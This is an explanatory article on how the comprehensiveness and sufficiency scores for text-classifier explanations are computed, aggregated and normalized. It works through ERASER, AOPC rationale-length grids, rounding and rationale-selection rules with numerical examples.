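# Aggregation and normalization choices in comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores

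## How are comprehensiveness and sufficiency computed?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are two scores that researchers in natural language processing use to judge explanations of text classifiers. A text classifier assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review or "supported" and "refuted" for a factual claim, and predicts the class with the highest probability. The explanations consist of words from the text that supposedly led the classifier to its prediction. To compute comprehensiveness, researchers delete those words, run the classifier again, and measure how far the probability of the predicted class falls. To compute sufficiency, they do the same but delete everything except those words.

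Most such explanations start with an attribution method, which gives every token (a word or part of one) an importance score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe these scores as distributing credit or blame for one prediction among the parts of the input. LIME, for instance, runs the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple linear model to the results. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient of the classifier's output along a path from a blank input to the real one. Other researchers use attention weights, which a transformer already computes when it combines information from different tokens. These methods disagree considerably. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

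The usual standard for choosing between them is faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. They separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their worst case, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but has little to do with how the model made the prediction. Erasing the words the explanation highlights and rerunning the model might reveal this problem, which can't be detected by asking people whether the explanation looks good.

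### The two scores

The standard formulas come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which annotators had marked the words or sentences that support each label. A subset of tokens offered as the explanation of a prediction is called a rationale, whether a person or a program selected it. Write p(x) for the probability of the predicted class on the full text x, p(x∖r) for its probability once the rationale r is gone, and p(r) for its probability on the rationale alone. Then:

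comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

The class stays fixed throughout. If the classifier switches from "positive" to "negative" after the deletion, p still means the probability of "positive".

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a probability of 0.90 for "positive", and an attribution method puts "superb" and "loved" at the top of its ranking. Those two words are the rationale. Three more runs of the classifier supply everything else:

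| Input | Probability of "positive" | Fall from the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.90 | |
| Review without the rationale | 0.30 | 0.60 (comprehensiveness) |
| Rationale alone | 0.80 | 0.10 (sufficiency) |
| Empty input | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.60, which means that removing those two words eliminates most of the classifier's confidence. Higher is better. Sufficiency is 0.10, which means that the two words alone recover nearly all of the original probability. Lower is better for this score, so the name is confusing: a high sufficiency score means the rationale is insufficient. Neither formula uses the last row, which shows that the classifier assigns a high probability to "negative" when it has no text.

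### Where the two ideas came from

DeYoung and colleagues credit both halves of the test to earlier work. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to highlight the phrases in film reviews that justified the label. They then made "contrast examples", copies of each review with one or all of the highlighted phrases masked out, and trained a classifier so that its confidence in the label would be lower on the copy than on the original by a set margin. With rationales, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2% at the largest training size. Comprehensiveness instead uses the same comparison as a measurement on an already trained classifier.

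The names come from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2019), which used them for conditions that a good rationale should meet. Sufficiency required the rationale to predict the label exactly as well as the full text does. Comprehensiveness required the leftover text to leave more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does, by at least a constant. Yu and colleagues needed both conditions because they were training one model to select words and another to classify from those words alone. The first model might select the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The second could then infer the label from the word's position, so the selection would be sufficient without explaining the label. It would fail the comprehensiveness condition, because all the real evidence would still be in the leftover text.

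Yu and colleagues had a third condition, compactness, which kept the rationale short and mostly contiguous. They point out that without it, the whole text would trivially count as sufficient. The ERASER formulas have no such term. If the entire review above is used as its own rationale, sufficiency is a perfect 0.00 and comprehensiveness rises to 0.80. Both scores are better than those of the two-word rationale, even though the full review doesn't show which words mattered. Whoever runs the test therefore has to limit the rationale's length some other way, and most of the problems with these scores come from that choice.

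The two scores can also disagree about a single rationale. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that they can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Redundant evidence is one cause of disagreement. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) describes an abusive Wikipedia comment with two insults, only one of which the annotator had highlighted. The highlighted insult alone fully preserved the prediction, but deleting it lowered the probability by only 0.001 because the second insult was still there. The paper also gives an example of the reverse, a pair of sentences in which a man is sitting on a couch in one and lying down in the other. The annotator marked the two verbs. Deleting them lowered the probability by 0.999, yet the verbs alone preserved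 almost none of it. Neither rationale is obviously bad, and a single number that combined the two scores would hide these differences.

### Negative values and flipped signs

Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident after the rationale was removed, which DeYoung and colleagues find hard to reconcile with the rationale having been the reason for the prediction. Negative sufficiency is more ordinary. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, show a film-review sentence for which the words "the greatest family-oriented" alone get a higher probability of "positive" than the full sentence does, because the other words push the classifier away from that label.

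Is a negative sufficiency better than zero? By the letter of "lower is better", yes, and results tables treat it so: in the 2019 ERASER baselines, LIME scores −0.154 on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, against 0.022 for attention. But a rationale that reproduces the classifier's behaviour exactly would score zero, and one that lifts the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 has overshot. Carton and colleagues take roughly this view and count every negative fall as zero. They also turn the score around, so that higher is better:

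reversed sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r))

For the film review this gives 0.90, where ERASER gives 0.10. A published sufficiency of 0.90 could therefore describe an excellent rationale or a terrible one, depending on the formula used. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) also makes higher scores better, but it does so by swapping the two terms, which gives the same rationale −0.10. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts both scores to generated text and treats high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness as better, the reverse of ERASER for both scores.

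Clipping negative falls to zero raises the average fall. If one text has a fall of 0.10 and another has a rise of 0.10, the plain average is zero, but clipping the rise to zero makes it 0.05. Carton and colleagues treat comprehensiveness this way, so a set of meaningless rationales whose effects scatter around zero will look slightly comprehensive. They report that their qualitative trends hold without the clipping, so the effect was presumably small in their data.

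Two other departures from the ERASER recipe are easy to miss. Kamp and colleagues illustrate sufficiency with the probability of the correct label, not the predicted one. This makes no difference when the classifier is right, but it reverses the sign of the score when a two-class classifier is wrong. If the review above were negative, deletion would raise the probability of the correct label from 0.10 to 0.70, and comprehensiveness would be −0.60 instead of 0.60. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using correct labels in the evaluation at all, because a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts only whether the prediction changes, so in a two-class task, a deletion that lowers the predicted label's probability to 0.49 counts the same as one that lowers it to 0.01.

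### What "deleting" does to the text

Deleting words often leaves text that nobody would write, and a classifier trained on ordinary prose may respond to it erratically. A fall in probability therefore reflects both the loss of evidence and the strangeness of the remaining text.

Zaidan and colleagues worried in 2007 that the ungrammatical text left by deleting words would disrupt more elaborate language processing, and suggested masking the words instead. For four small transformer classifiers, Kamp and colleagues found that removing and masking gave similar scores. Replacing the words with other words is a bigger change. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared attention-based rationales with random ones of the same length, keeping the rationale and either deleting the rest or replacing it with tokens from other texts. For a Llama 3.2 model on a task about whether one sentence follows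 from another, the attention-based rationales beat the random ones 86.4% of the time under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. That was the widest gap in their comparison. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the two procedures gave almost identical results.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trained BERT models on texts with missing words as well as whole texts, so that inputs with missing words would no longer be unfamiliar. On one dataset, the best sufficiency score that a random search could find rose from about −0.02 to 0.15, where lower is better. Retraining produces a different model, so this doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of unfamiliar inputs, but it suggests that some of the good scores on ordinary classifiers come from unfamiliar inputs that happen to raise the predicted probability.

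### From importance scores to one published number

The formulas above score one rationale on one text. Turning these scores into a results table, with one number per attribution method and dataset, takes five more steps.

1. Cut the scores into a rationale. Shanklin and colleagues describe keeping the k highest-scoring tokens as the most common rule. After the cut, a token that barely made it counts exactly as much as the one at the top.

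2. Choose the lengths, that is, the values of k. DeYoung and colleagues offer two options: the average length of the human rationales in the dataset, or a grid of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Hsia and colleagues use 10% alone, Basu and Chakraborty 20%. On a 20-word review, 10% is two words. On ERASER's film reviews, which average 774 tokens, it is about 77.

3. Average over the lengths, if there are several. ERASER calls the result AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve".

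4. Normalize, or don't. ERASER leaves the falls as they are, while Carton and colleagues rescale them by the null difference, the fall from the full text to the empty input (0.80 for the film review).

5. Average over inputs. Kamp and colleagues write this out as a plain mean over the dataset, so a ten-word text weighs as much as a thousand-word one, and a fall of 0.60 on one text cancels a rise of 0.60 on another. The order of the last two steps matters too, since an average of ratios is generally not the ratio of the averages.

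In ERASER's baselines for film reviews, which use a BERT-based classifier from 2019, LIME has a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and attention has 0.129, even though the attention scores agree better with the words that human annotators marked. Each score is averaged over rationale lengths within a review and then over reviews, with no normalization.

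## What does averaging over several rationale lengths do?

A score averaged over several rationale lengths, such as AOPC, doesn't depend on a single cut-off, but it does depend on which lengths are averaged. In the worked example below, the same ranking of the same text gets a comprehensiveness of 0.325 under one published method and 0.606 under another.

### From image regions to text

AOPC comes from image classification. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) used it in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* to compare heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its importance to a classifier's decision. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked them by the heatmap. Then they overwrote the squares with random pixels one at a time, most important first, and recorded the classifier's score for the predicted class after each step.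 With a good heatmap, the score should drop steeply at the start because the squares that the classifier relies on are overwritten first.

A graph of these measurements is a perturbation curve. Samek and colleagues summarised it by the average fall:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summing over k = 0, 1, …, L

x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image after removing k squares, f is the classifier's score, and L is the number of steps. The result is then averaged over all the images. On a graph of the score, each drop in score is the vertical gap between the curve and its starting height, so adding up the drops approximates the area over the curve, which explains the name.

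They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of each image, because they cared only about the order of the highly relevant regions. They also plotted AOPC for every L up to 100 instead of picking one value. On MIT Places, a dataset of scenes, the plot showed that heatmaps built from gradients clearly beat a random ordering at least at the start of the curve, a qualification that a single average would have hidden.

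DeYoung and colleagues brought the idea to text in ERASER, where the inputs differ enormously in length. The average text in e-SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, has 16 tokens. In Evidence Inference, which consists of articles about clinical trials, the average is 4,761. Deleting the first 100 tokens one at a time would use up the sentence pair several times over and barely touch the article. DeYoung and colleagues therefore set the lengths as percentages, namely the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, so that the measure would be comparable across datasets. Their formula follows Samek's closely:

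AOPC comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σ [p(x) − p(x∖rₖ)], summing over k = 0, 1, …, |B|

B is the set of five bins, |B| is the number of bins, and rₖ contains all tokens up to and including bin k. For sufficiency, p(rₖ) replaces p(x∖rₖ).

Percentages make rationale lengths comparable only as shares of the text. The top 1% of an average Evidence Inference article is about 48 tokens, which is three times as long as an entire e-SNLI text. The top 50% is about 2,380 tokens. A rationale that long is hard to see as an explanation, but it has the same weight in the average as the 48-token one.

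The ERASER paper's other option, the average length of the human rationales, requires less computation because each score needs one altered text instead of five. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used the five percentages because many datasets have no human rationales to average, and because scores can't be compared between datasets if the length changes with the dataset.

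### A grid is a set of weights

Suppose that an attribution method, method A, ranks the tokens of a 100-token text, so that 1% is exactly one token. Deleting tokens in that order gives these falls in the predicted class's probability:

| Tokens deleted | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

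On the ERASER grid, the falls are 0.10, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, and their plain average is 0.39. The software library *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), which compares attribution methods on transformer classifiers, uses a grid that runs from 10% to 100% in steps of 10%. With the same classifier and ranking, the average of the ten falls on that grid is 0.606.

Any such average is a weighted sum of points on the perturbation curve. ERASER gives equal weight to the points at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Three of the five are at or below 10%, so 60% of the weight goes to short rationales. A true area would instead weight each part of the curve by its width. If we join method A's five points and the origin with straight lines, the average height of the curve between 0% and 50% is 0.469. The stretch from 20% to 50% counts for much more in this average than in ERASER's AOPC, which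 is closer to an average over a logarithmic axis, where the gaps between the five lengths are more nearly equal.

The weights are easier to interpret from the position of a token in the ranking. Each rationale contains all the shorter ones, so the top token is missing from the text at every length, while a token in the middle is missing only at the longer ones. The extra fall that comes from deleting a group of tokens therefore counts once for every length that includes the group. As a share of the lengths in the grid, that gives:

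| Position in the ranking | Weight on the ERASER grid | Weight on the 10%–100% grid |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 20% to 50% | 0.2 | 0.8 falling to 0.6 |
| 50% to 100% | 0 | 0.5 falling to 0.1 |

For method A on the ERASER grid, the extra falls are 0.10, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. Multiplying them by 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 respectively and adding the products gives 0.39 again.

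On the 10%–100% grid, a method's score for a 100-token text is the same whether it ranks the decisive token first or tenth, because the shortest rationale already includes all ten top tokens. On the ERASER grid, the same change would matter a lot, but the order of the bottom half of the tokens is irrelevant. ERASER's emphasis seems more sensible if the point of an explanation is to show somebody a few words, because nobody will read a rationale that contains 80% of the text. However, a fifth of the ERASER score for a 100-token text depends on deleting one token, which makes the score sensitive to ties and near-ties at the top of the ranking.

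Short lengths raise the average sufficiency score, whereas they lower comprehensiveness. A classifier that sees one token out of a hundred usually has little evidence, so its probability falls a long way. Suppose keeping method A's top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 tokens lowers the probability by 0.70, 0.45, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.02. The ERASER average is 0.304. If the falls from 30% upwards are 0.06, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0, the average on the 10%–100% grid is 0.05. A grid of longer rationales therefore tends to improve both scores, raising comprehensiveness and lowering sufficiency, without improving the explanation.

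Averaging also discards the shape of the curve. Method A has the same ERASER comprehensiveness as a method with a fall of 0.39 at all five lengths, where removing the first token causes the whole fall. It also ties with a method whose falls are 0, 0.10, 0.35, 0.70 and 0.80, which misses the important tokens at the shorter lengths. Anyone who plans to show users the top 1% of tokens would want to know which curve their method has. When two curves cross, changing the grid of lengths can reverse the order of the methods.

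### The term for zero tokens

Both AOPC formulas start the sum at k = 0 and divide by one more than the number of steps. In Samek's version, x₀ is the untouched image, so the k = 0 term is f(x₀) − f(x₀) = 0. Including this term lowers AOPC by about 1% when there are 100 further steps, but by a sixth when there are five further rationale lengths. With five, Method A's comprehensiveness drops from 0.39 to 1.95/6 = 0.325.

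The ERASER paper leaves some doubt about whether the k = 0 term belongs in the formula. The formula has six terms and a divisor of six, but the text lists five bins and doesn't define a bin 0. The natural interpretation is that k = 0 means no tokens, as it does for images. But DeYoung and colleagues may have intended a plain average over five bins and kept the "+1" from the older formula. Researchers comparing their scores with the ERASER baselines need to know which is right, because a difference of one sixth is as large as many differences between attribution methods.

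Within one table of comprehensiveness scores, the zero term multiplies every score by 5/6, so the order of the methods and the ratios between their scores stay the same.

For sufficiency, by contrast, keeping zero tokens means running the classifier on the empty input, so the k = 0 term equals the null difference, provided it isn't negative. This is usually the largest fall on the curve. For method A, the null difference is 0.80, the same as the fall after deleting all 100 tokens. Adding it to the five sufficiency falls raises the average from 0.304 to 2.32/6 = 0.387.

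The extra term adds the same amount, in this case 0.80/6, or 0.133, to every attribution method's score on the same text and classifier. It therefore keeps the order of the methods but changes the ratios between their scores. If two methods have five-point averages of 0.10 and 0.30, the better one scores three times as high. With the extra term, the scores become 0.217 and 0.383, and the better one scores less than twice as high.

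Comparisons between classifiers are even less reliable. A classifier with a null difference of 0.80 gets a sufficiency score 0.083 worse than one with a null difference of 0.30, even if their falls at the five nonzero lengths are identical. This penalty is unrelated to the explanations, since the empty input contains no rationale. There is therefore a good case for leaving the k = 0 term out of sufficiency, or at least for stating that it is included.

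Grids that run up to 100% have this problem in reverse. Deleting every token gives a comprehensiveness fall equal to the null difference, and keeping every token gives a sufficiency fall of zero. On the 10%–100% grid, one of the ten values averaged into each score is therefore the same for every attribution method that gives all the tokens a positive score.

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) handle the endpoints in a third way. They average over every number of deleted tokens from 1 to N, the length of the text, and divide by N, with no term for the untouched text. For sufficiency they delete the lowest-ranked tokens first, so they keep the top N − 1 tokens, then the top N − 2, and so on down to none. Both scores therefore include the null difference once, with a weight of 1/N, which is 5% for a 20-word text and under 1% for a 132-word text, the median length in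 their sample of IMDB film reviews.

Averaging over every rationale length, from one token to all N, removes the arbitrary choice of percentages, but it is still a choice of weights. The token at rank i gets a weight of (N − i + 1)/N, so the weight declines evenly down the ranking. This method also takes more computing time. A film review of 132 tokens needs 132 altered texts per score instead of five, and an average Evidence Inference article would need 4,761.

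### Rounding in short texts

A percentage of a short text is rarely a whole number of tokens. On an 18-token sentence, the ERASER percentages are 0.18, 0.9, 1.8, 3.6 and 9 tokens, so implementers have to round them. Rounding up gives rationales of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 9 tokens, while rounding down gives 0, 0, 1, 3 and 9.

Suppose deleting the top 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 tokens of the sentence produces falls of 0.30, 0.40, 0.46, 0.50 and 0.60. Keeping only those tokens produces falls of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.02, and the null difference is 0.80.

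| Rounding rule | Rationale lengths | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1, 2, 4, 9 | 0.420 | 0.234 |
| Up, with the repeated length dropped | 1, 2, 4, 9 | 0.450 | 0.193 |
| To the nearest whole number | 0, 1, 2, 4, 9 | 0.360 | 0.314 |
| Down | 0, 0, 1, 3, 9 | 0.272 | 0.434 |

Rounding down makes two of the five rationales empty. Each empty rationale adds zero to the comprehensiveness sum and the full null difference to the sufficiency sum, which in effect adds the k = 0 term back twice. Between the best and worst rows, comprehensiveness changes by a factor of 1.7 and sufficiency by a factor of more than 2.

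The problem affects only short texts, but these are common. A text needs at least 100 tokens for its top 1% to include a whole token, and at least 20 for its top 5% to include one. In Edin and colleagues' samples from two popular datasets, the median text had 19 words in SST2 (sentences from film reviews) and 20 in SNLI (sentence pairs). In ERASER, texts average fewer than 100 tokens in e-SNLI and in CoS-E (commonsense questions, averaging 28 tokens), and more than 300 in each of the other five datasets. Zaman and Belinkov applied the ERASER percentages to the same kind of sentence-pair task as SNLI. On texts this short, the five-point grid often has only three or four distinct points.

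When a percentage yields the same rationale as the previous one, ferret's code skips it, then takes a plain mean of the remaining scores, with no k = 0 term. This prevents one deletion from counting twice. However, the grid can then differ between texts, and even between attribution methods on the same text, because the library first discards all tokens with negative scores.

In one example, Attanasio and colleagues explain a classifier's probability of "positive" for the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", which the tokenizer splits into seven tokens. A simple gradient method gives all seven a positive score, so its average can include up to seven different rationales. LIME gives only three tokens a positive score, so its average can include at most three rationales, none of which contains either occurrence of "great". LIME's low comprehensiveness of 0.01 may well reflect a bad explanation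 here, but the two methods' scores are averages over different sets of rationale lengths.

A variant of Integrated Gradients does even worse on that sentence, with a comprehensiveness of 0.00 and a sufficiency of 1.00. All seven of its scores are negative, which leaves no rationale to test, so the ferret code returns default values of 0 for comprehensiveness and 1 for sufficiency. A measured sufficiency could not exceed 0.92, the classifier's original probability of "positive", because a probability can't fall by more than its starting value. The defaults reasonably penalize an explanation with no supporting tokens, but averaging over a dataset mixes them with real measurements.

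### Which grids are in use?

Researchers use different grids. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, used ferret's default settings, which average over 10% to 100% of the positively scored tokens. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, computed normalized versions of both scores at the top 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of tokens. They plotted the six values as a curve for each attribution method instead of averaging them, which shows the lengths at which the methods differ. Their 1% point has the rounding problem, since the texts average about 25 tokens.

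*Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for the EvalxNLP toolkit, lists "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These need no list of rationale lengths because they perturb all tokens at random according to their importance scores. The toolkit also offers two measures based on perturbation curves, one for deletions of 0% to 20% of tokens and one for 0% to 100%, but these track the classifier's accuracy over a dataset, not the probability of a predicted class. It computes the 0%–20% measure with the trapezoidal rule, which takes the area under straight lines between the points, so unevenly spaced lengths would get weights in proportion to the gaps around them.

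The following table shows the result of applying each set of lengths to method A's curve. The values for Samek's and Edin's procedures assume straight lines between the points given earlier, and the ferret value assumes that every token has a positive score.

| Source | Lengths | How they are combined | Method A's fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | First 100 image squares, up to 15.7% of the image | Mean, including a zero term | 0.34 (first 15 tokens) |
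| DeYoung and colleagues | 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% | Mean; the formula has a sixth term | 0.39, or 0.325 with a zero term |
| Zaman and Belinkov | 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% | Mean | 0.39 |
| Attanasio and colleagues | 10% to 100% in steps of 10% | Mean, repeats skipped | 0.606 |
| Manna and Sett | 10% to 100% in steps of 10% | Mean, through ferret | 0.606 |
| Edin and colleagues | Every number of tokens from 1 to N | Mean | 0.58 |
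| Ferreira and colleagues | 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% | Plotted, not averaged | No single value |
| Hsia and colleagues | 10% | Single length | 0.45 |
| Basu and Chakraborty | 20% | Single length | 0.50 |
| EvalxNLP | None for the soft scores | No grid | No value from this curve |

Researchers have continued to use a single rationale length since AOPC was introduced. Basu and Chakraborty's 2026 work uses a fixed 20%, which has the advantage of being easy to understand.

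Published results show why the grid has to appear next to the score. In the ERASER baselines, LIME has a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093 on film reviews. Manna and Sett report 0.72 and 0.02 for LIME with a small BERT-type classifier on SST-2, which also consists of text from film reviews. A grid of longer rationales would shift both scores in these directions. But the classifiers also differ, and the SST-2 texts are single sentences rather than reviews of several hundred tokens, so these scores can't show whether LIME explained one classifier better than the other.

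## How are importance scores turned into a rationale?

So far, "the rationale" has mostly meant the top-ranked tokens, but researchers also use other rules to select tokens from importance scores. Each rule holds something constant across attribution methods and lets something else vary.

| Rule | Same for every method | Can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of tokens | Number of tokens in every text | Share of the text, between texts |
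| Fixed share of the text | Number of tokens within each text | Number of tokens, between texts |
| Cut-off on the score | Minimum score | Number of tokens, between methods and texts |
| Positive scores only | Sign of the scores | Number of tokens, between methods and texts |
| Best contiguous span | Number of tokens, in one unbroken piece | How many high-scoring tokens the span includes |
| Length chosen per input | Maximum length and selection criterion | Number of tokens, between methods and texts |

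The sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" from Attanasio and colleagues shows how much the rule matters. They list the scores from several attribution methods, including SHAP, which estimates a token's importance from its average effect across many combinations of tokens. Here are three of them:

| Token | SHAP | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| movie | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
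| for | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| a | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| great | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| nap | −0.00 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Four of the rules give these rationales:

| Rule | SHAP | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three tokens | Great, movie, great | movie, great, nap | for, nap, ! |
| Score above 0.08 | Great, movie, great | Great, movie, great, nap | nap |
| Positive scores only | All except "nap" | All seven | for, nap, ! |
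| Best span of three | Great movie for | great nap ! | great nap ! |

### Fixed numbers and fixed shares

The top-k rule ignores the size of the scores, so SHAP's 0.35 for "great" counts the same as its 0.12 for "movie". This lets researchers compare methods whose scores are on different scales, because multiplying all of a method's scores by ten leaves its rationale unchanged.

Turning importance scores into a rationale requires a value for k, the number of tokens in the rationale. One option, from DeYoung and colleagues, is the average length of the human rationales in the dataset, which they call k_d. The score then measures how much the prediction changes when the classifier loses as many tokens as people typically need. They concede that this forces them to pick a particular threshold.

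The human average depends on what the annotators had to do. In ERASER's film reviews, the original annotators marked 9.35% of the tokens in the training texts and 7.45% in the validation texts. When DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the evidence in 50 validation reviews, the share was 19.1%. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) gives 31% for the test reviews. For a review of 774 tokens, these shares give rationales of 58 to 240 tokens. There is also no particular reason for a classifier to rely on as many words as a person does.

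A fixed number of tokens and a fixed share of the text can produce rationales of very different lengths when texts vary in length. If k is fixed at 72 tokens, which is 9.35% of an average film review, the rationale covers 36% of a 200-token review but under 3% of the longest training review, which has 2,809 tokens. A fixed share of 9.35% would give these two reviews rationales of 19 and 263 tokens. Neither rule favours one attribution method over another on a single text, but a fixed number makes it much easier to score well on short reviews.

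Jain and colleagues set the length of a rationale as a share of the text. They use the average share that human rationales cover, rounded to the nearest ten percent, or 20% for datasets without human rationales. Their system, FRESH, trains a new classifier on the rationales alone, so that no other words can influence its predictions, and they judge the rationales by that classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy. For Evidence Inference they keep 10% of the text, although human rationales cover only 1.3% of the training texts in ERASER, mainly because they use only the articles' abstracts. A share that suits one version of a dataset may therefore be quite wrong for another.

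They also tried keeping the highest-scoring 20% of all tokens in the dataset, after guaranteeing every text a minimum, rather than 20% of each text. This lets a text with many important words have a longer rationale. But comparing scores between texts isn't always meaningful. Attention weights, for example, add up to roughly one within each text, so the average token in a ten-word text has about ten times the weight of one in a hundred-word text.

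Jain and colleagues' conclusion that the shared budget made no significant difference holds for scattered tokens but not for contiguous spans. For spans, five of their ten comparisons have p-values below 0.05, and the shared budget did worse in all five, by 1.3 to 4.3 points of F1.

All of these rules require first deciding what counts as a token. BERT splits rare words into pieces, and Jain and colleagues add up the attention on the pieces to score the word. This gives a word in four pieces more chances to accumulate attention than a word in one piece. Averaging the scores instead would remove this advantage and could change which words reach the top k.

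### Cut-offs and signs

A cut-off keeps every token whose score exceeds a set value. The ferret code offers this option, and can also keep a fixed share or a fixed number of tokens. Unlike top-k, a cut-off uses the size of the scores, so a method that scores only one word highly can return a one-word rationale.

The drawback is that the rationale's length depends on the scale of the scores. With a cut-off of 0.08, Gradient's rationale for the sentence above has four tokens and LIME's has one. If we divide Gradient's scores by three, its top score drops to 0.077 and the rationale is empty, even though the ranking and relative sizes of the scores are unchanged. A comparison at a common cut-off therefore reflects both which tokens a method ranks highly and how large its scores are.

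Rescaling each method's scores to add up to one would put them in the same units, but the average score would then be one divided by the number of tokens. A cut-off of 0.08 would therefore be easy to reach in a seven-token sentence and nearly impossible to reach in a film review. A cut-off makes most sense when the scores have a natural unit, such as an estimated change in probability.

Keeping only positive scores amounts to a cut-off at zero, which no positive rescaling can affect. It removes tokens that, according to the attribution method, count against the prediction. A small linear model shows the effect. Suppose that the output is

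0.5 + 0.3a + 0.1b − 0.2c

where a, b and c are each 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. With all three present, the output is 0.7. An attribution method that reports 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 has described this model exactly. Building the rationale from the top of that ranking gives:

| Rationale | Output without it | Comprehensiveness | Output with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
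| a | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| a, b | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| a, b, c | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Comprehensiveness peaks at two features and then drops, because deleting c raises the output. A rule that keeps only features with positive scores stops at a and b. Averaged over the available lengths, the rule raises comprehensiveness from 0.30 to 0.35 and lowers sufficiency from −0.10 to −0.15. Both scores look better with the rule, although the attribution scores were perfect in either case.

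Keeping only a and b also makes the model more confident, raising its output from 0.7 on the full input to 0.9. So c belongs in an explanation of why the output isn't 0.9, but not in an explanation of why it is as high as 0.7. Reversed sufficiency treats any rise in output as no change, so it gives all three rationales the same perfect score of 1.

The positive-only rule also treats attribution methods unequally. If a method reports only the magnitudes 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the rule removes nothing because every score is positive. The ranking becomes a, c, b, the falls are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and the average comprehensiveness is 0.20, compared with 0.35 for the signed scores. Part of this gap is justified, since the magnitudes rank c ahead of b. The rest arises because the average for the signed scores leaves out the full deletion, which would lower it from 0.35 to 0.30.

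Because ferret removes negative scores before it applies its grid, the six attribution methods that Manna and Sett compared using ferret may have deleted different numbers of tokens as well as different tokens.

### Contiguous spans and larger units

Scattered tokens are hard to read, so Jain and colleagues also tested a contiguous rule, which sums the scores in every span of k neighbouring tokens and keeps the span with the highest total. Like top-k, this rule holds the length equal, but it also includes any tokens that lie between the high-scoring ones in the span. LIME's best three-token span in the nap sentence is "great nap !", with a total of −0.01. This span includes the second "great", which has LIME's lowest score in the sentence.

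Crowdworkers found spans easier to read than scattered tokens. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, they rated the readability of FRESH's spans 3.68 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.50 for its scattered tokens. Spans also carry some information regardless of the attribution method. People identified a film review's sentiment 84% of the time from a random span, but 65% of the time from the same share of random scattered tokens. The choice between spans and scattered tokens made little difference to the FRESH classifiers, whose F1 scores never differed by more than 0.05 for the same attribution method and dataset.

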